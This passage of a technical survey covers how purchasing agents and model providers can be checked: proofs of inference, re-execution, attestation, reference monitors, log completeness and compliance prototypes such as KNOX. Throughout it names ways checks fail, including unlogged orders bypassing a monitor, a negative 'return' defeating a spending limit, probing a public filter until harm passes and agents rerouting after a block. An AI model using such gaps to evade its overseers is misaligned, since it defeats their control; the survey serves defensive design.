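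Only the policy is secret, and any payment that goes through is still public. The agent may also work out a simple rule by trial and error. If it can test as many amounts as it likes, halving the range each time, it needs only about 16 tests to find, to the cent, a hidden limit of up to $500.

Fatonie and colleagues let a replaced policy remain valid for a set period, because the change may reach other chains late. If the period is an hour and the firm removes a supplier at noon, the agent can still pay that supplier until one o'clock. The domain can shut everything off immediately, but only for all its agents at once. An outage at the domain also stops all payments, unless it issues verdicts that last long enough to cover the outage, but longer-lasting verdicts are harder to take back.

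The draft has example code, but its tests of the guard use a stand-in that doesn't check real proofs. The draft also suits the $500 limit poorly, because a verdict has no public field for the day's total and the guard therefore can't tell whether the domain used the right total. The firm would do better to keep the total in the guard's public code and use private verdicts for rules about single payments, such as a maximum price for toner.

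## Checking that the stated model produced the output

When the purchasing agent sends an invoice to the model API, the firm pays for a particular language model, but neither the text it gets back nor the payment ledger shows which model was used.

### Why a provider might switch models

Larger models cost more to run. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) at $0.90 for a model with 70 billion parameters and $0.10 for one with 8 billion. A provider that charges for the larger model but runs the smaller one keeps the difference. Providers can also save smaller amounts in ways that are harder to notice. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists lower numerical precision, a compressed cache, and pruned or distilled weights (another name for parameters, the numbers a model learns in training). Outside evaluators also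 can't confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

Judging the quality of the answers is a poor substitute for checking which model produced them. Chan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with an automated judge, and it received 0.89, against 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Human evaluators gave the smaller model 0.52 and the larger one 0.88.

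Knowing which model answered does not limit the agent's authority. The firm's ordering service rejects a $900 order because it exceeds the $500 limit, whether the request came from the genuine model or a substitute. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, adds that an agent whose code has passed attestation is still a threat if it can quietly acquire new tools. The model check matters for the choices that the policy leaves to the agent. A substitute may buy the wrong toner within the limit, and a malicious invoice may hijack it more easily than it would the model the firm tested.

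### Proving the computation

A proof of inference shows that a reply y satisfies

y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the model's program, W its weights, x the prompt and r the random seed used to choose among likely words. The provider first publishes a commitment to W, a short fingerprint that no other weights will match. It then attaches a proof to each reply, which the customer can check without having W.

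Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a short polynomial. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and a prover that claims a false total will almost certainly fail to keep its answers consistent. For steps that are awkward to write as sums and products, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a published table.

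Proving is slow because the proof has to account for every intermediate number. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports about 117 billion committed values, including the weights, for one 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters. Sable does its arithmetic modulo a prime p of about 2³¹, so 5 and p + 5 count as the same number. Some sums inside the model reach 2³⁰. If a total could exceed p, a dishonest prover could change the computation and still satisfy the equations, so Sable also proves bounds that keep every total below p.

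Speeds have improved a great deal since *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported results for the small model GPT-2. The table also draws on Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

| System | Model size, in parameters | Reported proving speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
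| zkGPT, 2025 | 124 million | One inference in 21.8 seconds, on a CPU | Solberg |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 1,000 tokens in 14.3 hours | Infobae |
| Attestable, August 2026 | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | Xia and colleagues |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 110 tokens per second | Help Net Security |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | Solberg |

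The figures are only roughly comparable, because the systems run on different hardware and prove different things. Attestable reported its own figures, which it labels alpha results according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, and it has not published its code. Some published times are projections rather than measurements. For example, *NanoZK* (2026) projects about two minutes for GPT-2 on graphics processors, based on CPU tests of smaller models.

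Proving that a model produced an output still takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve, a research prototype from Anthropic, needs 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving software. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and its proofs cost 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request at rental prices. If the purchasing agent makes 20 such requests before placing one order, the proofs cost $1.28 and occupy a GPU for about 31 minutes. The agent could place its order without waiting, but then a failed proof would arrive too late to stop the order.

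### What a proof covers

These systems prove the computations of an integer model, a version of the original that uses only whole numbers and gives different answers. Solberg found that the integer model's first choice of next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions in a test text. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with their integer model, and none matched its top choice at every token. A provider that wants to prove its replies exactly therefore has to serve the integer model.

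Customers also need to know how much of the reply the proof covers. FlashProve's main benchmark checks one token per request, though an option checks them all. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and would accept a reply the provider had cut short. Sable's proof covers every generated token, the random sampling and the decision to stop. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits only models with public weights. FlashProve hides the weights but handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, which may be too few for a long invoice and the agent's instructions.

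Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment if the weights are public. If they are secret, the customer learns only that the replies came from whatever model the provider committed to, which is still useful if an evaluator has tested the model under the same commitment.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove that an output came from the stated model while leaving ordinary floating-point serving unchanged. Its main reported proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Part of the argument that the proof hides secrets is unfinished.

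### Rerunning the computation

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies the fraud proofs of optimistic rollups to AI models. A node puts down a deposit and posts an answer. Anyone may rerun the model and dispute the answer through a bisection game, which narrows the disagreement to a single step. Nodes normally run a fast version of the program on ordinary hardware. A second version is used only in disputes, when the blockchain runs the contested step on a simple virtual machine.

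In 2024 this looked like the only practical way to check a large model. Conway and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model in 32 gigabytes of memory and thought that a zero-knowledge proof of it might need terabytes or more. FlashProve can now prove the output of a model over 50 times as large with about 290 gigabytes of memory.

Re-execution takes little compute when nobody cheats, but the answer becomes final only when the dispute window closes, and the firm's toner would probably be delivered before then. Challengers also need the weights and the prompt, so the method doesn't suit a proprietary model or a confidential invoice.

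If the firm has a trusted copy of the model, it can rerun a random sample of its own requests without a blockchain. Zhou gives a bound for a provider that passes n such checks:

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

ε is in effect the share of answers that could be wrong, and α is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With 100 checks and α = 0.05, ε is at most 3% if the provider can't predict which requests the firm will rerun.

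Allen and colleagues describe a faster statistical check. The provider commits to every number the model computed for a reply, and the verifier picks one output and traces a random path back through the layers, checking each step. This adds only milliseconds. The check can catch a provider that ran a different model, but researchers have not yet shown that it catches one that fabricates the numbers.

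### When honest machines disagree

Rerunning a model works as a test only if two machines running the stated model on the same input get the same result, and they often don't. Computers round floating-point numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

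A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many requests it handles at once. Because the GPU rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different result. When two words are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then differ. For example, one machine might order ten boxes of paper while another orders twelve. In a bisection game, the honest node could then lose its deposit because its GPU rounded differently from the blockchain's virtual machine.

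*Deterministic kernels* remove the differences. A kernel here is a small GPU program, such as one that multiplies matrices. Allen and colleagues describe Verde, a system that fixes the order of floating-point operations so that different hardware gives identical results. Conway and colleagues instead use fixed-point numbers and a software library that rounds the same way everywhere. Both approaches require the provider to change how it serves the model, and fixed-point numbers can reduce accuracy. Randomness is easier to handle, since the parties can agree on the seed in advance.

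*Error bounds* let the provider keep its ordinary GPU software. In TAO, also described by Allen and colleagues, the provider commits in advance to how far the result of each operation may vary. These limits combine proven bounds on rounding error with differences measured on approved hardware. Resolving a dispute means narrowing it to one operation, such as a single matrix multiplication, and checking whether its result falls within the limit. A dishonest provider may still be able to alter the output, because a deviation within the limit could change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

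*Committee votes* can settle cases that the proven bounds don't. Several nodes rerun the disputed operation and compare the claimed result with the measured limits. This requires most of the committee to be honest, whereas a deterministic bisection game needs only one honest challenger.

### Attested execution and the three methods compared

A provider can also run the model inside a TEE with a confidential GPU, which produces a signed report linking the prompt and reply to the loaded code. This is the fastest method and needs no change to the model's arithmetic, but it is subject to the hardware weaknesses described earlier.

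| Method | Extra cost | Extra delay | What the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | About 40 to 95 times the computing time | Minutes for a few thousand tokens | The proof system and the software that checks the proof |
| Optimistic re-execution | One more run per challenger | Up to the full dispute window, often a week | One honest challenger that has the weights and the prompt |
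| Attested execution | From almost nothing to nearly 40% | Usually under a second | The chip's maker, whoever has physical access, and the code that loads the weights |

A firm that already runs its agent on a confidential GPU gets most of the third method's benefit for little extra money. Proofs are better suited to an evaluator or regulator who can check a few replies later.

### Optimistic TEE-Rollups

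Chan and colleagues combine all three methods. A request goes through these steps:

1. The customer encrypts the query q with the TEE's public key. The TEE decrypts it, loads the weights and computes the reply r.
2. The hardware signs Hash(q), Hash(r) and a nonce, together with the measurement of the program. The node publishes r, the signed report and the measurement.
3. The customer checks the signature and can use the reply about half a second after asking. Chan and colleagues call this provisional finality.
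4. For each batch of replies, a smart contract draws a random number. With probability ρ, it picks one reply and demands a zero-knowledge proof of it. A node that fails to provide a valid proof loses its deposit.
5. Otherwise a dispute window opens. Challengers rerun queries and can start a bisection game, which first finds the model layer where the results diverge and then the matrix multiplication within it.

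With ρ = 0.01, the paper claims an average delay of 0.8 seconds and a cost of $0.07 per query. These figures come from simulations that model the confidential GPU's slowdown using NVIDIA's benchmarks, not from measurements of a working network. All six authors work for DGrid AI.

### How large the penalty must be

Let G be what a node gains from one false reply, L the deposit it loses if caught, and P the probability of being caught. Chan and colleagues reason that a rational node won't cheat if (1 − P)G < PL, which means

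L > G(1 − P)/P

If random proof demands are the only check and each reply has a 1% chance of facing one, the deposit L must exceed 99G. But the algorithm draws once per batch, with a 1% chance of demanding a proof, and then checks only one reply. In a batch of 100, each reply therefore has a 0.01% chance of being checked, so L must exceed 9,999G. Deterring a node from falsifying the whole batch takes almost as large a deposit, more than 9,900G, because the node gains 100 times as much and has a 1% chance of being caught.

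At the prices above, a node that secretly runs the small model on a 4,096-token request saves a third of a cent, so a deposit of $33 is enough to deter simple model substitution. But if a dishonest node can earn $500 from a false reply, perhaps by steering an order to a supplier that shares the money, the deposit has to exceed $5 million.

Chan and colleagues suggest setting ρ to 1 for valuable transactions, such as a $1,000 trade. The published algorithm would then require a proof for every batch but still check only one reply in each, so a batch of 100 would again give P = 0.01. The algorithm also opens a dispute window only for batches that don't require a proof, so with ρ = 1 nobody could challenge the other 99 replies. This is probably an oversight, and batches of one would avoid both problems.

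The claimed overhead fits the weaker version of the scheme. According to the paper, verifying one proof costs $45 and generating it takes more than 1,200 seconds. If every query had a 1% chance of a proof demand, that would add $0.45 and 12 seconds to the average query, far more than the claimed totals. One proof per hundred batches of 100 adds less than half a cent and about 0.12 seconds. A network therefore can't combine the advertised price with the 99G deposit.

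### Whether challengers can recompute the reply

Chan and colleagues don't rely on proof demands alone. If P_f is the probability that a challenger notices a false reply, then

P = 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − P_f)

and a single honest, active challenger brings P close to 1. The deposit would then hardly matter.

However, a challenger has to compute F(q), and q was encrypted so that only the TEE could read it. The node publishes only the query's hash. The paper says that a dispute usually reveals only intermediate numbers, which protects the prompt during the dispute, but it doesn't explain how a challenger gets q to find the error. Unless the customer releases the query, P_f is zero for everyone else, and the calculation then depends on proof demands. This gap also matters if somebody steals an attestation key, because the paper relies on challengers to catch the resulting false replies.

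The firm, as the customer, knows q, so it could act as its own challenger if the weights are public and it can rent a large enough machine. The signed hash would let it prove which query it had sent. If it secretly chose 5% of its requests to rerun, a deposit above about 19G would be enough even without proof demands. But the agent would already have acted on the reply, and taking the node's deposit would not cancel the order.

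### Whether the attestation covers the weights

The paper's attestation scheme identifies the program but not the weights, so it does not make model substitution impossible, as the paper claims it does. The registry lists the permitted program measurements for each model, and the contract rejects any other measurement. But the program loads the weights after it starts, and the signed data contains hashes of only the query and the reply. The same serving program can often run both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of a model, and its measurement is the same for both.

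The claim holds only if the measured program contains the expected hash of the weights and loads only weights that match it. The paper doesn't state this requirement. A check would be easy to add, either by building it into the program or by including a hash of the weights in the signed data, much as Omega reports a stored measurement of its model.

Newer proofs could also make the random checks more effective. At Solberg's cost of 6.4 cents per proof, proving a randomly chosen tenth of all replies would add less than a cent to the average request, and a deposit above 9G would deter cheating without any challengers. Each proof is over 100 megabytes, too large for a blockchain, so the firm would have to check the proofs itself. The node would also have to serve the integer model. Otherwise, it could answer honestly and still lose its deposit the first time it was asked for a proof.

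## What can be proved about an agent's conduct

A proof that a particular model wrote an order doesn't show that the firm's policy allowed the order. Suppose the insurer asks for evidence that the purchasing agent followed its policy in March. The firm could send an attestation report, a month of signed log entries and several cryptographic proofs, but the insurer would still have to work out what each one shows.

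### Five claims

"The agent kept to its policy" combines five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Attestation and a reproducible build that links the measurement to source code together support the claim that the machine loaded the right code. But Rhodes and Kang (2026) point out in *Proof of Execution* that an attested enclave can still carry out a sequence of actions that nobody authorised. For example, the attested monitor might reuse an earlier approval instead of running the spending check again.

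*The check ran on this request.* The evidence is either a decision signed by the monitor, containing hashes of the request and the policy, or a validity proof that the policy program reached its verdict from that request. The check may still have no effect, as in OpenShell's default audit mode, which lets violations through. An agent might also get approval for one request and then send another. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) explains that a proof of authorisation can't rule this out, because it covers the intended request, not what the software later executes. Something has to compare the approved request with the executed one at execution, as the guard in ERC-8354 does.

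An auditor can prove that every recorded action passed the check by verifying the log's signatures and hashes, then matching each action with an earlier "allow" decision that covers it. A log of 40 approved orders passes even if the agent placed an unrecorded 41st order with a credit card number it found among the invoices.

The evidence that the log includes every action is the way the firm has closed off the agent's other routes to the outside. Even if all 41 orders are in the log and within the rules, they may be for toner that doesn't fit any of the firm's printers.

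*The actions achieved what the rule was for.* The $500 limit is meant to stop the agent from wasting money, but an agent can obey it and still buy $500 of toner the firm doesn't need every day. Evidence about waste has to come from the stockroom, market prices and people who know what the firm needed.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and halts it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far. It doesn't know what the program will do next, or what it would have done with different data. A rule that the monitor enforces exactly must therefore meet three conditions:

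- It judges each run of the program on its own.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. If P is the set of permitted runs, then every run outside P has some step i such that no continuation of its first i steps belongs to P.

"Never pay an unlisted supplier" is a safety property, because the run is bad from the moment the payment goes out. So is the $500 limit, as long as the monitor remembers the day's total, d. Schneider writes such rules as a condition followed by an update. For a payment of x dollars to payee p, with L as the supplier list, the firm's rule is

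p ∈ L and d + x ≤ 500 → d := d + x

If the condition fails, the monitor halts the agent. Letting the monitor refuse the request instead would not change which rules it can enforce.

A guard needs memory because individually permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent whose disclosures were each within the user's consent but together exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the task made no measurable difference, while one that considered the disclosures together prevented all of these violations.

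*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to agents whose actions can't be undone. A monitor that must decide before each action and never interfere with a compliant agent can enforce only safety properties, and only those for which it has enough memory and can establish the relevant facts. To enforce a daily cap for each supplier, for example, the monitor needs a counter for each supplier and day, and a clock it can trust.

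"Eventually file the report" isn't a safety property. However long the agent has delayed, it might still file the report at its next step, so no finite record shows a violation. The monitor can refuse every action except filing the report, but the agent can still do nothing.

A deadline doesn't solve this. The rule "File the report by six o'clock" is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent the violation by halting the agent, because time still passes. Schneider uses a time limit of this kind to show that such monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. They can enforce "Place no new order until yesterday's report is filed", which is probably close enough to what the firm wants.

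A monitor that can hold actions back has more options. For example, the ordering service could queue the day's orders and release them only after the agent files its report. As Ray explains, this works only before the orders go out. A monitor that must decide on each order immediately has to either let it through without knowing whether a report will follow or block an agent that would have filed one.

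### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose the firm now lets the agent read /payroll so that it can order enough supplies for each office. The agent may use the number of employees, but its orders must reveal nothing else about the payroll. Imagine two versions of March that differ only in salaries. The agent buys paper from supplier A when salaries are lower and from supplier B when they are higher. Neither purchase is wrong on its own, but together they show that the choice depends on salaries.

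Clarkson and Schneider named such rules in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary rule is a set of permitted runs, and a system obeys it if all the system's runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by all the runs it can produce. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on the system's other runs.

The payroll rule can be written in the form that Pandey and colleagues use. For a run t, let n(t) be the number of employees, b(t) everything the agent reads apart from the payroll, and o(t) its orders. Then for every pair of runs t and t′ that the agent can produce,

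if b(t) = b(t′) and n(t) = n(t′), then o(t) = o(t′)

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violation of such a rule, however capable it is. Any run agrees with itself, so an agent that could produce only that run would obey the rule, and flagging the run would be a false alarm for that agent. In their experiments, nine language models that checked one action at a time almost always approved the leaking runs, but flagged the leak when shown both runs together. None of the six guardrail systems they surveyed compares runs.

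Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent could break the formula above without leaking anything, for example by tossing a coin between A and B. The firm needs a looser rule, that the chance of each order must not depend on salaries, and its evidence will be statistical. If the agent picks A 50% of the time with one payroll and 60% with another, the firm would need about 390 runs with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at a 5% risk of a false alarm.

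Looser rules can also fail when someone restricts the agent further. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or a secret bit, with the choice left open. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret, although it does nothing that the original couldn't do. Safety properties still hold after such changes, so a firm that adds restrictions doesn't need to recheck a rule such as "never pay an unlisted supplier", but it may need to recheck a secrecy rule.

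Pandey and colleagues mention an older way to enforce secrecy exactly, by running a separate copy of the program for each level of confidentiality. The firm could give one copy of the agent invented salaries and the true number of employees, and send out only that copy's orders. Those orders can't depend on the real salaries, because that copy never received them. If the firm knows in advance that the agent needs only the number of employees, it is simpler to give the agent that number instead of the payroll.

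### Stricter rules as substitutes

Since a monitor can't enforce secrecy exactly, it enforces a stricter safety property that guarantees secrecy. Schneider's example is "no sending after reading a file". The monitor starts in a state that allows everything, and when the agent reads a file, it moves to a state that blocks all sending.

Under this rule, the agent can place orders only before it opens the payroll, so its orders can't depend on salaries. But the agent read the payroll to decide what to buy, so it can no longer buy anything. A substitute always forbids some harmless runs and, in the extreme case, every action.

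The label checks described earlier are less drastic, but labels that track only copied data miss what the agent reveals by choosing between A and B. According to Pandey and colleagues, labels that also track how data influences decisions block nearly every disclosure once the agent has read the secret.

Schneider warns that the substitute rule works only if its definition of "send" covers every way a program can send data, and that a program may have many, some deeply buried. For the purchasing agent, that includes writing to /reports if outsiders can open the folder. The monitor's state must also last as long as the agent's memory. If the monitor resets overnight and the agent has kept notes on the salaries, the agent can send them in the morning.

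### Why a log can't prove its own completeness

Suppose the log for March contains 40 orders. It would be identical if the agent had placed a 41st without going through the monitor. Signatures and hash chains can detect changed or removed entries, but not an order that was never logged. Evidence that the log is complete must therefore come from the boundary around the agent, which has to force every order through the monitor (complete mediation).

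Rhodes and Kang, who work for the company AlphaBitCore, make this dependence explicit. In their design, a single component carries out every action that has a lasting effect. They show that the record is complete under three conditions:

- No credentials other than that component's can cause a lasting change.
- The component gets a signed receipt from the recorder before it acts.
- Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

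They also bound the probability that an attacker gets a false record accepted. It is at most

ε_crypto + ε_record + ε_input + ε_clock

ε_crypto covers forged signatures and hash collisions and is negligible. The other terms are the probabilities that an action escapes the record, that an action depends on an input nobody declared, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. If the firm thinks there is a 1% chance that some forgotten key can also place orders, the bound can't fall below 1%, however strong the cryptography is.

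The first condition can fail because of a forgotten key, or because the agent can send email and a supplier accepts orders that way. The firm also has to decide what counts as an action, because a record of every connection, such as Airlock's, may omit some orders.

The firm can check the log against other parties' records. If the ordering company's statement lists 41 orders and the log lists 40, an order bypassed the monitor. This works only for actions that leave a record the firm can see. A supplier that receives leaked prices, for example, won't send the firm a statement. Payments on a rollup avoid this problem because a payment takes effect only when it is recorded in the ledger.

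### Proving a program safe before it runs

Instead of watching a program, the firm could require a proof that the program can't break the rule. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed a way to do this for software from an untrusted supplier:

1. The firm publishes its safety policy in formal logic.
2. The supplier compiles the program and writes a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The firm's software works out from the compiled code exactly what has to be proved, then checks that the supplier's proof proves it.
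4. If the proof is valid, the firm runs the program as often as it likes without further checks.

Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it is quick and happens only once. The firm has to trust its own policy and the checking software, but not the supplier or the compiler, and it doesn't need a signature. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches and the firm rejects the program, or the proof still matches and the altered program is also safe. Necula tried the method on network packet filters and on a short assembly program that adds up a list.

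A proof of this kind covers every run the program could produce, so it can also prove that the program obeys rules that no monitor of single runs can enforce. Clarkson and Schneider show that the usual techniques for proving safety properties can be adapted to such a rule if a fixed number of runs is always enough to show a violation, as two are for the payroll rule.

These proofs rely on invariants, which are statements that stay true at every step. The firm's ordering service has a simple one, d ≤ 500, where d is the day's total. The total starts each day at zero, and the service adds x only if d + x ≤ 500, so the invariant still holds afterwards. A person can check this in a minute.

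A language model has no comparable invariant. The program that runs it is mostly matrix multiplication. It could be proved that this program stays within its own memory, but the same proof would hold for a malicious model's weights. The order the model places depends on billions of weights, and nobody has found a property of them that guarantees the model will not obey instructions in invoices. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, describes verifying a whole system that contains a large language model as currently impractical, and suggests run-time checks to complement other assurance. The sensible course for the firm is to prove properties of the reference monitor and use it to check what the model does.

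*Tether* (2026) states seven safety properties for a policy of 24 rules for agents and proves that no sequence of allowed actions can break them, whatever its length and starting point. A language model drafts the proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step. The language model doesn't have to be trustworthy, because Lean rejects faulty proofs. If the system can't find a proof, it looks for a sequence of allowed actions that breaks the property. For instance, it could find that a rule letting the agent save invoice summaries in /reports and another letting it email files from /reports together allow a leak. The proofs cover a simplified model of the agent's actions, so they help only if the real actions match that model.

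### When the formal rule misses its purpose

The proof about the ordering service has a gap, because the rule does not require x to be positive. Suppose the agent submits an order for −$400, a "return" of goods the firm never bought. The supplier ignores it, but d falls to −400, and the agent can then spend $900 on real goods while d stays at or below 500. Schneider recommends looking for such gaps by deriving consequences from the formal rule and trying it on particular cases. Asking how much money could leave the account in one day would probably reveal this one.

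*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that more precise rules about an agent's history can depend on content that an attacker can write. For example, a rule that an agent may pay only invoices marked as approved gives no protection if the sender can add the mark.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching a proof to each action instead of to the program. The rule becomes a formula that equals zero exactly when the rule holds. An equality becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. If the three listed suppliers have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the test for payee p is

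(p − 1)²(p − 2)²(p − 3)² = 0

The result for supplier 2 is 0, so it passes, while the result for supplier 4 is 36, so it fails. A short cryptographic proof shows that the result is zero, so the recipient doesn't have to inspect the agent or repeat its work. Gabbay stresses that the certificate covers only the encoded rule, and that mathematics, logic and cryptography alone can't ensure that the rule matches what people wanted from it.

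The gap is widest for rules in ordinary language, such as "act in the client's interest". The firm must replace such a rule with something a computer can evaluate. It could use a formal test, such as whether the agent bought each item from the cheapest listed supplier, but an agent that ordered cartridges one at a time and paid for delivery each time would still pass. Or the firm could use a second language model to judge each order. A proof of inference could then show that the stated model processed the order and output "yes", but not that this output was correct.

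Ray shows that a judge that misses a given share of bad actions must wrongly block at least a certain share of good ones, and that no combination of judges using the same information can lower this minimum. Suppose 10 of 1,000 orders are against the firm's interest, and the judge misses 10% of bad orders and blocks 5% of good ones. It lets one bad order through and blocks about 50 good ones.

Even these rates may not hold in use. An attacker can word an order to deceive the judge, and error rates measured on ordinary orders are a poor guide to how often that would work. Blocking an action also changes what the agent tries next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models that found other unsafe routes after a monitor had blocked the direct one. The insurer could verify that the judge approved all 40 of March's orders, but somebody would have to check what arrived and what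 it cost to learn whether they were good purchases.

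## Systems that issue evidence of compliance

Researchers have built prototypes that produce the insurer's evidence automatically while an agent works. Each supports some of the five claims: that the machine loaded the right code, that the check ran on a given request, that every recorded action passed, that the record includes every action, and that the actions achieved the rule's purpose. The prototypes differ most in whom the insurer has to trust.

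### Proof that a filter ran

Suppose the software company runs the purchasing agent on its own servers and keeps the agent's prompts secret. It advertises that a public, open-source filter checks everything the agent does, but the firm can't see whether the filter is there at all. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a proof for this situation. It works as follows:

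1. The company loads the filter and a wrapper program into a TEE, and the hardware measures both.
2. The wrapper then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. The agent can reach a language model only through a proxy inside the TEE. The proxy applies the filter to inputs, tool calls and replies.
4. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and a hash of the user's message and the agent's reply.
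5. The user checks the signature and the hash, and compares the measurement with one computed from the public source code.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw in an AWS Nitro Enclave. Verification failed every time they changed a line of the filter, a byte of the signed document or the text of a reply. This confirms that the comparisons work but doesn't test whether the enclave can resist an attack.

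Running inside the enclave slowed the filters and the agent's replies by 25% to 38%. In one test the average reply took 2.83 seconds instead of 2.05. Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and verifying it took 5. The enclave needs a larger machine because it keeps its whole kernel and all its software in memory. That machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, $0.192 instead of $0.0104. A company whose agent already runs on a machine of that size would not face the same increase.

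The filter was not very accurate. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, missed 46% of unsafe items (a recall of 0.54), and each of those could still carry a valid proof. Of the items it flagged, 41% were safe. A dishonest company can also study the public filter and test attempts against it until something harmful gets through. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as a proof of safety.

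The user has to trust Amazon, whose hardware signs the document. In this test the user also had to trust an outside service, because the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through an API. The measurement covers the code that makes the call but not the model that answers it, so the service could have switched to a weaker model without changing the proof. Running Llama Guard inside a TEE would fix this, but it would need more memory.

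If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the wrapper's filter, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts, not executable code, from the company.

In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, a user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advised against it and attached a proof. The hash covered only the reply, so the proof would still be valid if someone presented the reply as the answer to a different question.

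The system supports the claim about the right code only for the wrapper and the filter. It also supports the claim that the check ran, but only for each reply separately. It keeps no record across replies, so the company could show proofs from days when it complied and none from other days.

### KNOX and its manifest for each prompt

The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision before selling them. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that is meant to give several regulators evidence they can each check without seeing the model's weights. The system compares each action with a plan made from the user's request, which a general filter doesn't take into account.

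A planner model receives the user's prompt, a list of tools with the system calls each one needs, the applicable laws, and a stop condition such as a time limit. It produces an attested policy manifest, which contains the expected tool calls in order and the guards each action must pass. A second model, the executor, then carries out the task. Only the executor reads outside text, so a malicious invoice cannot influence the manifest.

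A reference monitor checks every tool call against four guards:

- *The trajectory guard* compares hashes. If eⱼ is the expected call at position j, the monitor admits an action α only if Hash(α) = Hash(eⱼ), so the tool, its parameters and its place in the sequence must all match.
- *The system call guard* uses seccomp, Landlock and limits on resources such as the number of processes. KNOX derives the permitted set from the tools in the plan, so a task that never opens a terminal can't start other programs.
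- *The regulation guard* handles disclosures of personal data. It describes each one by its sender, its recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the terms on which it is sent. A language model then judges whether the EU's data protection law (GDPR) or the US health privacy law (HIPAA) permits it.
- *The stop guard* halts the run when time or resources run out or someone sends a stop signal.

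The regulation guard needs a judge because the legal provision that applies to a message can depend on the recipient alone. For example, a different provision would apply if a hospital's agent sent lab results to a marketing company instead of to an insurer for payment. The judge can answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "not applicable", and the monitor blocks only messages judged "non-compliant". A person has to check the cases labelled "not applicable", perhaps after the data has gone out.

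KNOX records each call, check and result as a node in an attested execution graph. If mᵢ is the hash of node i's contents, the chain value is

cᵢ = Hash(cᵢ₋₁, i, mᵢ)

so removing or reordering a node changes the final value. A second hash covers the shape of the graph, which stops anyone from dropping a sub-agent's whole branch. The hardware signs both values once, at the end. Each model call also comes with a hash of the model's weights, which the attestation scheme for optimistic TEE-rollups lacked.

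The regulator checks the hardware signatures, recomputes the chain, and confirms that every admitted call matches the manifest. It can also tell a crash from tampering, because a consistent chain with no hardware signature counts as an unfinished run.

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 400 cases covering 40 kinds of application. The regulation guard has three rows because they tried three executor models with the same judge.

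| Guard | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 100% | 100% |
| System calls | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% |
| Regulation, Llama executor | 100% | 96% |
| Regulation, Gemma executor | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Regulation, Ministral executor | 100% | 90% |

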